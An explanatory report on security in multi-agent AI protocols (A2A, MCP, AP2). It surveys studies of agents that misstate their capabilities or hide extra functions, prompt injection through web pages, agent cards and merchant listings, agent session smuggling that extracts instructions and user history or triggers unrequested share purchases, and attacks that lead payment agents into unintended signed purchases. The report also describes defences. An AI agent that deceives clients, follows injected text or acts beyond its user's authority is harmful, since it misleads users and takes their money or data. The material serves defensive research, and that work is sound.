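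They found 30 further failures that appeared only when protocols were combined. For example, the booking agent might read a fare page through MCP and then hand work to another agent through A2A. Text hidden in the page could lead the booking agent to pass on more authority than the user gave it, even though every MCP and A2A message was valid. None of the protocols assigns responsibility for preventing this.

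These totals include more than broken rules. Zheng and colleagues call a finding a protocol violation only if the specification contains a binding requirement. The other findings include ignored recommendations and missing protections that the researchers believe a protocol should have. In *AgentRFC*, A2A's lack of a limit on delegation belongs to this last group because the specification doesn't require one. Both studies have separate categories for cases where a model misrepresents the protocol or resolves an ambiguous sentence incorrectly.

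The results also depend on the attacker each study assumed, since a protocol could be safe against one study's attacker but not the other's. Zheng and colleagues assumed an attacker who could control protocol messages, inject instructions, exaggerate an agent's abilities and widen delegated authority, but they took the security of the underlying connections for granted. Lotfi and colleagues assumed the attacker was a participant who follows the rules, so they did not use established tools such as ProVerif, which are built around an attacker on the network.

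*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) works towards positive guarantees by defining four properties that an MCP system should have, including keeping contexts separate, and examining whether a computer can decide if a system has them. But none of these studies proves that A2A as a whole is secure. Their best-established finding is that particular rules are missing.

### Authentic but untrue

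Even with all the missing rules in place, a status update could be wrong. Suppose the airline's system returns "request received", and the booking agent's model misreads this as a confirmed ticket. The agent's software then signs a "completed" update and sends it. The planning agent accepts the update because it comes from the right agent, concerns the right task, is a valid next status after "working" and is new, even though the user has no ticket. A dishonest booking agent could send the same update on purpose.

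In A2A, "completed" means the task finished successfully, but the agent that did the work decides when to apply the label. The five checks establish that the booking agent made this claim about this task, which will be useful if the user later demands a refund from the travel company. They don't establish whether there is a seat, so someone has to ask the airline to find that out before the user leaves for the airport.

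## Agents that declare one purpose and pursue another

When a booking agent falsely reports that it has bought a ticket, the airline's records can expose it. Other false declarations are harder to catch, and an agent can make them before it receives any order. The planning agent chooses a booking agent by reading its card, which lists skills and purposes that the planning agent cannot observe.

Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A2ASecBench*, describe the gap with two sets. Let *D* be the capabilities that an agent declares on its card and *A* the capabilities it actually has. Clients see only *D*. The researchers call an agent cloaked if it has at least one capability that it hasn't declared:

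*A* \ *D* ≠ ∅

An agent can also advertise a skill it lacks, so that *D* contains something missing from *A*. Comparing two fixed sets misses changes from one order to the next or within a single conversation. The mismatch can therefore take at least four forms.

| Mismatch | Example |
|---|---|
| False claim of skill | The booking agent's card offers refundable fares, but the agent can't buy them |
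| Hidden extra function | The agent books flights as promised and also sells travellers' details |
| Change after approval | The agent compared all airlines when the client tested it, but its operator has since made it favour one |
| Drifting conversation | The agent accepts a flight order, then uses its follow-up questions to learn about the user's finances |

A client may discover that an agent lacks an advertised skill the first time it places an order, but a hidden function can go unnoticed for much longer because the agent also does the job it advertised. Tests before approval can't reveal changes the operator makes later. An agent with an accurate agent card can also still misuse a conversation.

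Outsiders can't count how many A2A agents do something other than what they declare, because they can't see the agents' code. Many MCP tools have public code, so Shi, Zhang and colleagues could compare 19,200 tool descriptions with the programs behind them in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026). They asked a language model whether each description matched its code, asked again whether the two conflicted, and used a third query to settle disagreements. By this method, 9.93% of the descriptions were inconsistent with the code. The most common problem was claiming functions that the code didn't provide, and a small share of the servers accounted for most of the inconsistent tools.

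Much of this may be carelessness rather than deception. Shi and colleagues point out that developers often change a tool's code and forget to update its description. The rate of deliberate deception is therefore probably well below 10%, at least among these tools.

### What public cards contain

Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, looked for Agent Cards at the standard address on 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid ones. Two people independently read every card and agreed on 300 of them. After discussing the rest, they labelled 282 cards benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card looked like ordinary marketing but included an instruction to the reader to make its agent the top recommendation for certain cryptocurrency tasks.

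The annotators judged only the text, so they would have labeled a card with false claims as benign if its language was plain and modest. The scan also missed agents inside company networks and agents that publish their cards elsewhere. It shows that at least one operator has tried to influence the models that choose between agents, but it does not show how many agents behave differently from their cards.

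An agent can win a task by exaggerating its abilities on its card. *Agent In the Middle* describes a test by SpiderLabs, a research team at the security company LevelBlue, in which a host agent had to choose among four dummy agents based on their cards. A user asked for the value of one pound in dollars. One of the agents converted currencies, while another's card claimed that it did everything well and should always get the task. In its reasoning, the host's model classed the currency agent as directly relevant, but it chose the agent with the exaggerated card.

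The account describes only one selection and doesn't name the model, so it doesn't show how often this would happen. LevelBlue was mainly thinking of an attacker who has already broken into one minor agent and wants to see more of an organisation's traffic. The attacker could exaggerate the claims in that agent's card to attract tasks meant for other agents, read the users' data, and return a slightly wrong exchange rate that nobody questions.

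### A2ASecBench

Li and colleagues tested six attacks on the A2A project's official sample system, in which a host agent passes a user's requests to three remote agents. All four agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers adapted the system to travel, healthcare and finance by changing the agents' instructions, tools and cards. They prepared 100 cases per domain for each of five attacks. They measured the sixth, capability cloaking, on 100 ordinary tasks per domain.

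They then repeated four of the attacks with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a widely used program that screens a language model's inputs and outputs. The ranges below cover the three domains.

| Attack | What happened in a successful case | Success without guardrails | Success with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCard spoofing | The system failed to pick the genuine card from among near-copies | 82–83% | Not tested |
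| Capability cloaking | The system did not notice that one agent's behaviour differed from its card | 100% | Not tested |
| Half-open task flooding | Many tasks sat waiting for input and blocked other work | 100% | 85–91% |
| Cycle overflow | Agents kept sending a request back and forth without finishing | 100% | 66–73% |
| Agent-side request forgery | A remote agent fetched a private internal address and returned what it found | 100% | 23–48% |
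| Artifact-triggered script injection | A result containing code that a browser might run reached the client | 100% | 91–94% |

The spoofing rate is an average over several models, and Grok 4 resisted best. Each model had to find one genuine card among about ten. Random guessing would fail about 90% of the time, so the models did only slightly better than chance. In a follow-up test, the failure rate rose from 76% with three fakes to 95% with seven, but random guessing would already fail 75% and 88% of the time.

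These failures are hardly surprising, because some of the fakes differed from the original only in a version number or a single setting, and nobody could tell from the text which card came first. The models had no signatures to check, because the published template for the cards has no signature field. Spoofing is impersonation, not intent deception, and a client can largely prevent it by requiring a known company's signature.

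Capability cloaking, the attack closest to intent deception, had a 100% success rate. Li and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the system did not detect the mismatch between an agent's behaviour and its card. The sample system had no component that compared the two, so it could hardly have detected one. The result shows that A2A's sample code lacks such a protection, but not how well a detector would work.

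The cloaked agent wasn't subtle, either. Its instructions were to invent every answer, multiply all numbers by a large factor and add a banner announcing that the data were fabricated. This is closer to a false claim of skill than to the hidden function in the researchers' definition. The host's failure to react to results with this banner is still worrying, but a dishonest operator would hide the deception better, and the test did not measure a rate for that case.

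The cloaked agent also reduced the system's performance on ordinary tasks by between a fifth and a third. The score for these tasks fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare, and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance.

The guardrails worked best against request forgery, probably because a private internal address is easy to recognise. They were of little use against task flooding, in which each request looks harmless and the harm comes from the number of requests. Li and colleagues placed the guardrails where the user's requests enter the system, so they were poorly placed to check messages between the host and the remote agents. Guardrails between the agents might work better, but Li and colleagues didn't test this.

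All six attacks also worked on the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), with success rates of 98% for spoofing and 100% for the rest. ANP's end-to-end encryption doesn't help when the agent at the other end is the attacker.

### Conversations that leave their subject

An agent can also cause harm while doing what its card promises. In October 2025, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, described an attack it calls agent session smuggling. A malicious remote agent accepts a legitimate task, sends the client agent extra instructions or questions while the task is open, and then returns the result the client asked for.

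The researchers built a financial assistant that could read a user's portfolio and buy shares, and a malicious research assistant that supplied market news. In the first demonstration, the user looked at the portfolio and then asked for news about the AI market, a request the financial assistant passed to the research assistant. The research assistant replied with a series of harmless-looking questions, and the financial assistant gradually disclosed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. Its log has 17 entries between the request for news and the final answer.

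In the second demonstration, the research assistant delivered the news summary and also induced the financial assistant to buy ten shares, which the user had not asked for. The developers' test screen showed these steps, but an ordinary chat window would probably have shown only the summary.

Unit 42 had not seen the attack outside its own tests, and it published no success rate. It also found no flaw in A2A. The protocol has to let a remote agent ask questions, because a booking agent, for example, may need a travel date. A client therefore can't refuse all follow-up questions, so its model has to decide which ones belong to the task. Even if each question seems reasonable, the answers can together reveal far more than the task requires.

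A malicious agent can read the client's answers and adjust its next question, whereas text hidden in a fare page stays the same whatever the reader does. Unit 42 considers the risk lower when one administrator controls all the agents, but A2A exists largely to connect agents with different owners.

### "The card is signed, so the agent can be trusted"

Signed cards are a common recommendation against dishonest agents, and both Li and colleagues and Unit 42 include them among their proposed protections. But to get from a signed card to a trustworthy agent, a client has to accept five claims:

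1. The signature is valid.
2. The signing key belongs to the company named on the card.
3. The company's description of the agent is true.
4. The agent still works as it did when the company signed the card.
5. An agent that fits its card will act properly throughout the task.

The planning agent's software can check the signature and usually confirm who owns the key, using a certificate or its own list of trusted keys. But criminals can take over a legitimate company's website and replace its card. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues consider this worse than a newly registered fake, because clients may have already approved the company. Checking the signature reveals the replacement only if the criminals could not get the private key.

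The signature does not show whether the description is true. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues therefore treat a card's origin and the truth of its contents as separate properties that need separate checks.

The signature also covers only the card, not the model behind it. Mittal (2026) points out in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* that a provider can swap the model without changing the advertisement. Cards have a version number, but the operator decides when to raise it. A travel company could replace a capable model with a cheaper one, or start favouring an airline, and the old signature would remain valid.

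An agent with an accurate and current card can still misuse the conversation. The research assistant in Unit 42's demonstration could have had a signed card that truthfully offered market research. Unit 42 acknowledges that verified credentials prevent impersonation and help with later investigations, but do not prevent someone from subverting a trusted agent.

If a well-known travel company has signed the card, a customer has a sensible reason to prefer it to a stranger, because the company would lose business if customers caught its agent cheating. But that reason depends on the company's record and on the chance that somebody notices the cheating, and the signature only links the card to that record.

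### An objection from the 1990s

Researchers met an earlier form of this problem when they designed languages for agents to talk to one another. Two prominent languages, KQML from a US military research programme and Arcol from France Télécom, defined messages in terms of what agents believed and intended. In Arcol, for instance, an agent could inform another that it was raining only if it believed this and thought that the other agent did not.

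Munindar Singh objected in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* that such definitions don't suit independent agents built in different ways, because their beliefs and intentions "cannot be uniformly determined". Most programs contain no list of beliefs to inspect, and two programs with identical lists may act differently. An observer who saw an agent send "it is raining" therefore couldn't tell whether the agent had followed the language's rules. Arcol's rules also assumed that agents were sincere, which made the language a poor fit for commerce.

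In 1998, Singh proposed defining messages by public commitments instead. A seller's agent that joins a market might commit to answering requests for prices, quoting every buyer the same price within a given period, and honouring a quote if the buyer accepts in time. Others can check from the messages whether the agent keeps these commitments, without seeing its code or determining what it believes.

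The same approach would help with the biased booking agent. "Compares airlines impartially" describes a purpose, and a client could argue indefinitely about whether the agent fulfills it. The operator could instead promise to return the cheapest refundable fare from a named list of airlines and to state its commission on every offer. The planning agent's owner could then test the first promise against fares from another source. A2A doesn't define commitments of this kind, and the skills listed on an agent's card are mostly free text.

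It is easier to show that an agent broke a specific promise than that it had a bad purpose. However, if the operator publicly promises not to pass a traveller's date of birth to advertisers, a breach would happen on computers that the client can't see. An operator can also keep every promise and still mislead customers in ways the promises don't cover.

### Screening cards before use

A client can at least screen out cards that try to manipulate its choice. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built SECCARD, a program that examines a card before the client's own model reads it. It first confirms that all required fields are present, then applies fixed rules to find problems such as look-alike letters, suspicious addresses and unsupported performance claims. Finally, a separate language model judges the text. This model has no tools or memory, so instructions hidden in the card can skew its verdict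 but can't make it do anything else.

The researchers tested nine models as the judge. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of the 600 real cards to which they had added manipulations, and wrongly flagged one of the 60 original cards. Among the 310 cards from the internet, it caught 25 of the 28 that people had labelled suspicious or malicious, but it also flagged 14 benign ones, so more than a third of its alarms were false.

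Other models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 untrustworthy cards from the internet but also flagged 45.7% of the benign ones. On another set of 260 invented malicious cards, the detection rate ranged from 92.3% for GPT-5.5 to 25.8% for Mistral Nemo, a small model run locally.

SECCARD can recognise a claim that sounds deceptive, but it never contacts the agent, so it cannot check whether an agent whose card offers refundable fares can actually sell them. The researchers acknowledge this limit and suggest also checking the agent's behaviour once it has started work.

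### Testing agents and certifying the results

A client can test whether an agent has a skill by giving it a task with a known answer. For example, before sending real orders, the planning agent's owner might ask the booking agent for fares on ten routes that staff have already looked up. Because thorough tests take effort, Mittal proposes that an independent tester evaluate the agent and issue a signed statement of the results, called an attestation. Many clients could rely on the same attestation.

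In Mittal's design, the card would replace a bare claim of skill with an estimate, such as a 91% success rate on a named test. It would also give the date, the number of cases, the version of the agent and an expiry date. The tester would publish enough detail for others to repeat the evaluation and expose any invented results. Clients who trusted no tester could run their own tests, though this would take more resources.

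The argument for doing this comes from economics. In 1970, George Akerlof explained how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Buyers offer a price that reflects average quality, good sellers earn too little and leave, and average quality keeps falling. Mittal argues that the same can happen with agents. A company that spends money to make its agent reliable publishes the same card as a company that doesn't, and gets no extra work as a result.

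Let *g* be what a weak provider gains by passing itself off as a strong one, and *c* what it costs to keep up the pretence. On today's cards, *c* is close to zero because a false claim is free. Tests, attestations and memory of past failures all raise it. Honest advertising becomes the better strategy once

*c* > *g*

Mittal illustrated this with a simulated market in which good agents succeeded 92% of the time and poor ones 55%. When claims went unchecked, almost all providers stopped investing in reliability, and clients' success rate fell to about 55%. When *c* was 1.5 times *g*, it stayed near 92%. These numbers follow from Mittal's assumptions, so they clarify the argument but are not evidence about real agents. Nobody has measured *c* or *g* for an A2A service.

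Testing is also weak against deception. It works well when an operator sincerely overestimates its agent, which Mittal considers a central problem, but a dishonest operator might recognise the test orders and handle them properly while cheating ordinary customers. A tester could take the provider's money, or choose cases that happen to suit the provider. And a test of skills wouldn't normally reveal an extra function, since an agent that sells travellers' details can still find the right fare.

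An attestation goes out of date as soon as the operator changes the agent. Mittal proposes cancelling old evidence whenever the version changes, but this works only if the operator reports the change or clients notice different results. OWASP warned that there was no cryptographic way to attest a language model, so a client can't confirm that the model answering its order is the one that passed the test.

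Registries can help warn clients about a deceptive agent, but only after somebody has discovered the deception. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) proposes a search service that collects agents' capability cards from trusted registries and leaves out agents whose registration has expired or whose credentials the registry has revoked. A client would then stop finding a booking agent soon after the registry removed it.

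### Comparing behaviour with the declaration

The most direct check is to watch what a program does and compare it with its description. Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, did this for 16 MCP-style tools. Eight were benign, and the other eight were malicious versions with the same descriptions and visible functions. The system collected evidence in four stages, each more expensive than the last:

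- the tool's own description
- the requests it made to the operating system, such as opening a file or a network connection
- its effects when it ran in a simulated environment
- its source code

Fixed logical rules then determined whether the tool was admitted. They worked best with the first three kinds of evidence, classifying 88% of the tools correctly. This accuracy and the reported F1 score of 0.86 for blocking malicious tools imply that the rules missed two of the eight malicious tools and blocked none of the benign ones. Adding the source code exposed more risky behaviour but also led the rules to block more benign tools with wide powers.

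Ravindran and Deochake also tested 20 situations in which an agent was already using admitted tools, with rules that considered the task and earlier steps. For example, opening a network connection is normal when checking the weather, but not right after reading private files. The rules classified all 20 situations correctly, though the set is small and accuracy dropped when the researchers removed the rules about combinations of steps. *VIGIL* (2026) takes a similar approach to skills, which are packages of tools and instructions for an agent. It treats a skill's documentation as a contract and checks each action against it while the agent works.

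Both systems depend on access that the planning agent doesn't have. A company can run a downloaded tool in a closed environment and watch it, but the booking agent runs on the travel company's computers, so the planning agent sees only its messages and artifacts. The travel company could monitor its own agent this way, which would help if injected text had taken over an honest agent. If the company itself were dishonest, an outside auditor would have to control the monitoring.

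Unit 42 recommends context grounding, in which the client's software records the purpose of the user's original request and checks each later message against it. For example, if a research assistant that should be supplying news starts to discuss buying shares, the software ends the session. Unit 42 doesn't report any tests of this defence.

A relevance check would probably catch a sudden change of subject more easily than a slow drift. A booking agent that asks about the user's budget is still talking about the trip, even if it intends to use the answer to raise the price. Here, a fixed limit on what the planning agent may disclose seems safer than a judgement about relevance. The planning agent's software could let it share the route, dates and passenger names, and require permission for anything else.

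### Reputation

Since a client can't see inside an agent, it may have to rely on how earlier orders turned out. In Mittal's proposal, clients record whether results later proved correct and share those records, giving more weight to reports from agents they already trust. A provider that expects years of business therefore risks losing it by cheating. Reports also count for less as they age, so a good record from last year doesn't excuse poor results now.

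Reputation systems could reveal patterns that don't show up in any single order. If a thousand clients pooled their order records, they might find that one booking agent chose the same airline in 80% of the cases where others had cheaper seats. But clients would have to be willing to share their orders, which may contain private information or trade secrets. And if they only record whether the ticket was valid and refundable, the bias won't lower the agent's reputation.

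An operator with a bad record can also start again under a new name, and a group of agents can vouch for one another. Mittal acknowledges both problems and adds that reputation can favour established companies over better newcomers. Requiring a costly or hard-to-replace identity discourages operators from starting again, but it makes entry harder for honest newcomers too. A provider can also behave well for years and then cheat on one order large enough to be worth losing its reputation.

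### Asking a person

For actions that could do serious harm, Unit 42 considers human confirmation the most effective defence. The software that runs the agent would pause before a purchase or a trade and ask the user through a channel that the language model can't influence, such as a push notification or a fixed part of the screen. Otherwise, a model manipulated by another agent could write a misleading request for approval. The confirmation should therefore show the details of the action, such as "Buy 10 shares", taken directly from the pending tool call.

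Asking the user for approval would probably have prevented the unauthorised trade in Unit 42's second demonstration, since the user had asked only for news. It would have helped less in the first, where the financial assistant revealed its instructions and the user's history in ordinary answers. Software that asks for approval only before purchases would have let those answers through. Asking before every message would make the agents nearly useless, and a user who sees dozens of requests a day may stop reading them. Unit 42 also suggests showing the agents' activity as it happens, so an attentive user might notice that a simple question about the news had produced 17 log entries.

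Confirmation also can't correct for information the user never sees. If the biased booking agent offers a refundable ticket for $380, the user will probably approve it because it is below the $400 limit, without learning that another airline had a seat for $310.

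## When a valid signature covers the wrong instruction

A user who isn't told about the $310 seat may approve and sign for the $380 ticket, and every later check of that signature will succeed. Those checks don't establish that the user would have wanted the $380 ticket if they had known about the cheaper seat.

That conclusion depends on steps taken before anyone signs. The planning agent's model has to interpret the request correctly, turn it into limits such as "refundable" and "at most $400", keep to those limits while it reads text from strangers, and choose an offer that suits the user. A mistake at any of these steps becomes part of the signed order, and the signature then protects it from alteration.

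### What AP2 records

Payment companies need some version of this inference because they have to decide who pays when a purchase goes wrong. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an extension to A2A, in September 2025. In April 2026 it released version 0.2 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes login standards.

AP2 is built around mandates, which are signed statements of what a user has authorised. The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two kinds. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy certain items, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. Either can be open, meaning that it sets limits before there is a finished cart, or closed, meaning that it approves one particular cart. (Texts from 2025, such as the Cloud Security Alliance's *Secure Use of the Agent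 Payments Protocol (AP2)*, use the older names Intent, Cart and Payment Mandate.)

In the flight order, the planning agent is AP2's shopping agent and the travel company is the merchant. The user's digital wallet holds the card details, and the travel company's payment processor charges the card. The user approves mandates on a Trusted Surface, a screen that must run on ordinary code instead of a language model. If the user is present, the purchase goes as follows:

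1. The travel company writes the ticket and its price into a record called the checkout and signs it.
2. The planning agent prepares a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate for that checkout.
3. The Trusted Surface shows both to the user, whose approval produces the signatures.
4. The planning agent sends the Payment Mandate to the wallet, which checks it and returns a payment token.
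5. The planning agent sends the Checkout Mandate and the token to the travel company, which compares the mandate with the checkout it signed and has the card charged.
6. The travel company and the payment side return signed receipts.

Both mandates contain the same digest:

*h* = H(*signed checkout*)

If someone attaches the Payment Mandate for a $380 ticket to a $900 checkout, the digests differ and the payment fails. The digest also lets the payment companies confirm which purchase they are paying for without seeing a list of the items. In UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (2026), which explains how to use AP2 within a shopping protocol, the Checkout Mandate includes the merchant's full signed checkout, so the mandate's signature also covers the merchant's.

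A user may also want the agent to buy later, for instance when the fare drops below $300. In that case, the user signs open mandates that contain the limits and the planning agent's public key. Once the agent finds a suitable fare, it signs the closed mandates with its own key.

| Mandate | What it contains | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout | Limits on what the agent may buy | The user | The travel company |
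| Closed Checkout | Approval of one checkout | The user if present, otherwise the planning agent | The travel company |
| Open Payment | Limits on payment, such as a budget | The user | The wallet and, where involved, the card network |
| Closed Payment | Approval of one payment for that checkout | The user if present, otherwise the planning agent | The wallet, the card network and the processor |

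The travel company can therefore verify that the mandate has a valid signature, that it refers to the checkout the company signed, and that this checkout respects any limits in the open mandate. The signature may not be the user's, because AP2 also accepts one from an agent provider on a list of trusted companies. The merchant then relies on that provider to have obtained the user's approval.

The mandates don't have to contain the conversation in which the user asked for a flight, or the offers the agent turned down. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready merchants' websites are for buying agents, describes mandates as strong evidence of the signed facts, but not of whether the cart matched the user's request.

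AP2 is designed on the assumption that any language model could be an attacker and that preventing prompt injection is infeasible, so it aims to limit the damage. Its *Security and Privacy Considerations* says that a model may choose badly, but that checks against the user's limits keep the worst case "strictly bounded". A $400 ceiling rules out a $4,000 ticket, but a nonrefundable ticket under $400 would still pass unless the mandate also lists "refundable" as a limit.

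### Valid signatures on unintended purchases

*Whispers of Wealth* (2026), an early attempt to attack AP2 with prompt injection, had already observed that the protocol secures what an agent executes but not how it decides. It tested one shopping task in ten trials. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), Louck, Dvir and Stulman ran a much larger test on the sample software for AP2 version 0.2. They assumed an honest user and a malicious merchant that controlled the text and order of its own product listings and the contents of any cart it signed.

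| Attack | What the merchant's text changed | Success | Response of the proposed defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | The agent looked up another user's payment methods | 90% of 50 runs | Blocks it |
| Branded Whisper | The signed cart differed from the listing, for example in price | 56% of 50 runs | Blocks it |
| Selection Whisper | The agent recommended a dearer product because of a claim about the cheaper one | 73.3% of 90 runs | Asks the user |

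The rates were measured on the small Gemini Flash-Lite models that AP2's sample agents use or are moving to. Louck and colleagues reworded the first two attacks over three rounds, and the table gives the third-round results. Those two rates show what a persistent merchant could achieve, since the first-round rates were only 32% and 14%.

Selection Whisper is the most important attack for judging whether a valid signature reflects what the customer wanted. The cart contains a real product at its listed price, so every signature and digest is correct. The merchant's text makes a false factual claim and contains no command that a model could learn to ignore. The attack worked on all 17 Google models tested, at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%, and on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 41.1% of runs. It worked on Claude Opus 5 in only 1.2% of runs, often because the model checked availability with the merchant or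 declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand. Models can evidently learn to verify such claims, but a merchant or protocol designer can't choose which model a customer's agent runs on.

Google's own consumer assistant rejected the claim in all eight trials when a person pasted it into the chat. When the assistant fetched the claim from a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in 7 to 12 of 12 trials, depending on the wording. It never did so when the page lacked the claim. There were few trials, but the difference was large, and an agent normally gets product information by fetching it.

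AP2's limits helped where somebody had set them. The sample agent for absent users has a list of allowed payees and a price ceiling. On corrupted purchases from the tests, the list stopped all 634 diverted payments and the ceiling stopped all 534 inflated prices. Neither stopped any of the 597 carts with an extra item, because the total hadn't changed. The sample agent for users who are present leaves its limits empty, so there is nothing for a purchase to violate.

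In A-VIP, the defence that Louck and colleagues propose, the agent gets a single-use token tied to the logged-in user instead of telling the wallet whose cards it wants. Ordinary code then compares the signed cart with a record of what the merchant displayed, including each item, its price, the total and the payee. These two measures stopped the first two attacks without any false alarms. An additional scanner for suspicious wording did much worse, missing rewritten text in 79% of the Branded Whisper cases.

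The comparison with the listing rejected none of the 68 carts that Selection Whisper had produced, because they matched the listing. The third part therefore checks the price. If the cart costs more than the cheapest product that meets the request, and the user has set no budget, the software asks the user to confirm. It flagged all 68 carts. It also asked for confirmation on 16 of 24 honest requests for which the more expensive product was right. Those 16 were all the requests without a stated budget.

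Louck and colleagues write that stating a budget removes the needless questions without weakening the protection. That seems to overstate the protection. Under their rule, a stated budget counts as approval, so a planning agent with a $400 limit could be persuaded to book a $390 seat instead of a $310 one without asking for further approval. The rule also doesn't help when a biased booking agent never offers the cheaper seat.

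### Inputs that no mandate covers

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, looked at AP2 more broadly. They divided a purchase into five phases, considered five ways of deploying the agents, and catalogued 48 threats according to what each one corrupts:

- the meaning of a mandate (10 threats)
- the authority behind a signature (9)
- the software and directories that agents trust (13)
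- the state of the transaction (9)
- the records needed to hold somebody accountable (7)

They scored each threat by averaging a standard severity rating for software flaws with a rating for features of agents, such as autonomy and tool use, and multiplying by 0.97 because the attacks were demonstrations. For false information that reaches the agent before signing, this gives

0.97 × (8.3 + 6.5) / 2 ≈ 7.2

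which is just above the threshold of 7.0 for high risk. Eight threats reached that level in at least one type of deployment. Eight outside raters, who each scored 15 of the threats, agreed with the original severity band in 92.5% of cases. The scores rank how bad an attack would be, not how likely it is.

In one demonstration, a user asks a shopping agent to buy a camera later for no more than $50. A second agent on the planning side is supposed to compare the proposed mandate with the request, but an update to its instructions has made it too lenient. The merchant's catalogue and price tool suggest that the purchase may need a limit of up to $80 and leave the payee open. The shopping agent copies both the $80 limit and the open payee into the open mandates. The approval screen shows the $80 limit, described as headroom, and the user accepts it because there has been no warning. The merchant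 then charges $80 for the same camera.

This case went wrong because the merchant's text influenced the limit that was supposed to restrain the merchant. Nobody forged or altered anything, and the user did approve an $80 limit. Aviv and colleagues argue that catalogue text may report a price but must never justify raising a limit or dropping a restriction. They want the Trusted Surface to display the exact maximum, state when there is no restriction on the payee, and reject any maximum above the one the user gave.

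Another high-risk threat involves the risk information sent with a payment. In AP2's sample software, the shopping agent fills in this information without a signature, so a fraudster's own agent could falsely report that the cardholder has already passed an extra identity check.

No complete public AP2 deployment existed when the researchers did this work, so they built their own. Their demonstrations cover all eight high-risk threats and show that the attacks are possible. They can't show how many real shops would be exposed, or whether a bank's fraud controls would stop the payment afterwards.

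### Requirements that disappear by accident

An order can also go wrong before it is signed, even without an attacker. Each agent that receives a job writes its own brief for the next agent and may leave out a condition such as "refundable".

*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies of this problem. In one, by Li and Wang, the weakening of policy facts rose from 0% with a single agent to 85% when one agent delegated parts of the job to others. Another found that summaries tend to keep facts but drop the restrictions on using them. In the flight order, the booking agent might receive the traveller's date of birth without the condition that it be used only for the ticket. Putting the restrictions into structured fields didn't reliably help. A separate channel for constraints helped in a third study, of software that shortens long conversations.

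Losing a requirement and tampering with it can leave the user with the same nonrefundable ticket, but they call for different remedies. A program can detect that a requirement is missing only if someone has written it down explicitly, and a signature can protect only the requirements already listed. Chen and colleagues designed an experiment to measure loss and tampering separately.

### A signed list of requirements

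In the experiment, only the orchestrator agent saw the user's request. It wrote a handoff, which a relay passed to two workers and a merger. Each worker proposed part of the decision, and the merger combined the proposals. The system then either carried out the decision or refused to act.

The 48 main tasks were invented requests about computer access, payment approvals and new suppliers. Each had three settings to choose and two mandatory requirements, such as "if the security review is on, the supplier's remote access must be off". The text also contained preferences, irrelevant sentences and a withdrawn rule as a distraction. The preferences always conflicted with one of the requirements, so an agent that lost that requirement would tend to choose a wrong answer.

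The researchers compared five main forms of handoff:

- a free-text summary
- a structured list in JSON
- the structured list, with a language model checking the final decision
- a requirement manifest, with ordinary code checking the final decision
- the same manifest with a signature

A manifest pairs each requirement with an exact quotation from the request and a rule that code can test. For the flight order it might look like this:

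```
{"items":[
  {"quote":"The ticket must be refundable.",
   "rule":"refundable = true"},
  {"quote":"Don't spend more than $400.",
   "rule":"price <= 400"}],
 "once":"41d7c2b8",
 "task":"trip-204"}
```

The orchestrator's model proposes the items. Trusted code drops any item whose quotation doesn't appear in the request or whose rule it can't parse, adds the task and a one-time value, and signs the result. The model never sees the key. The runs used a shared-key authentication code, but the researchers later repeated all 832 checks with digital signatures and got identical verdicts. After the merger decides, code tests the decision against every rule. If the decision fails a rule, the merger can correct it once. After a second failure, the system refuses to act.

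Let *R* be the user's actual requirements, *M* the rules in the manifest and *a* the decision. A decision counts as unsafe if the system carries it out and it violates any requirement in *R*. The code can only establish that

*m*(*a*) = true for every rule *m* in *M*

It never sees *R*, so the decision is guaranteed to be safe only if the rules in *M* cover everything in *R*. The signature doesn't affect whether they do.

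### What the signature added

The researchers chose their main hypotheses in advance and ran 1,440 trials with Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. The table shows the share of trials that ended in an unsafe decision. The last row comes from a follow-up with the same model.

| Condition | Free text | Structured | Structured, model checks | Unsigned manifest | Signed manifest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
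| No attack | 62.5% | 56.2% | 18.8% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| A relay shortens the handoff | 75.0% | 56.2% | 16.7% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| A relay alters a requirement | 91.7% | 91.7% | 52.1% | 79.2% | 0% |
| A worker reads a false revision | 75.0% | 64.6% | 16.7% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| The merger reads that a requirement is optional | 60.4% | 52.1% | 18.8% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Injection before signing | 83.3% | 79.2% | Not tested | 41.7% | 37.5% |

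Across the three attacks in the middle of the table (an altered requirement, a false revision and a requirement described as optional), unsafe decisions fell from 69.4% with the structured handoff to 9.0% with the signed manifest. For the two attacks that left the handoff unaltered, the improvement came from writing the requirements as rules and checking them in code rather than from the signature, since the unsigned manifest did as well as the signed one.

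The signature helped when the relay altered a requirement. Without it, the code enforced the forged rule, and 79.2% of runs ended badly. No signed runs ended badly, because the system refused to act in 97.9% of them and had no usable manifest in the rest. This also meant that no user got a correct decision. That is a good outcome for a payment that a person can investigate afterwards, but a poor one for a job that has to finish overnight.

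When there was no attack, much of the improvement also came from refusals. The signed manifest cut unsafe decisions from 56.2% to 14.6%, but the share of correct decisions stayed at 43.8%, and the system declined to decide in 39.6% of runs.

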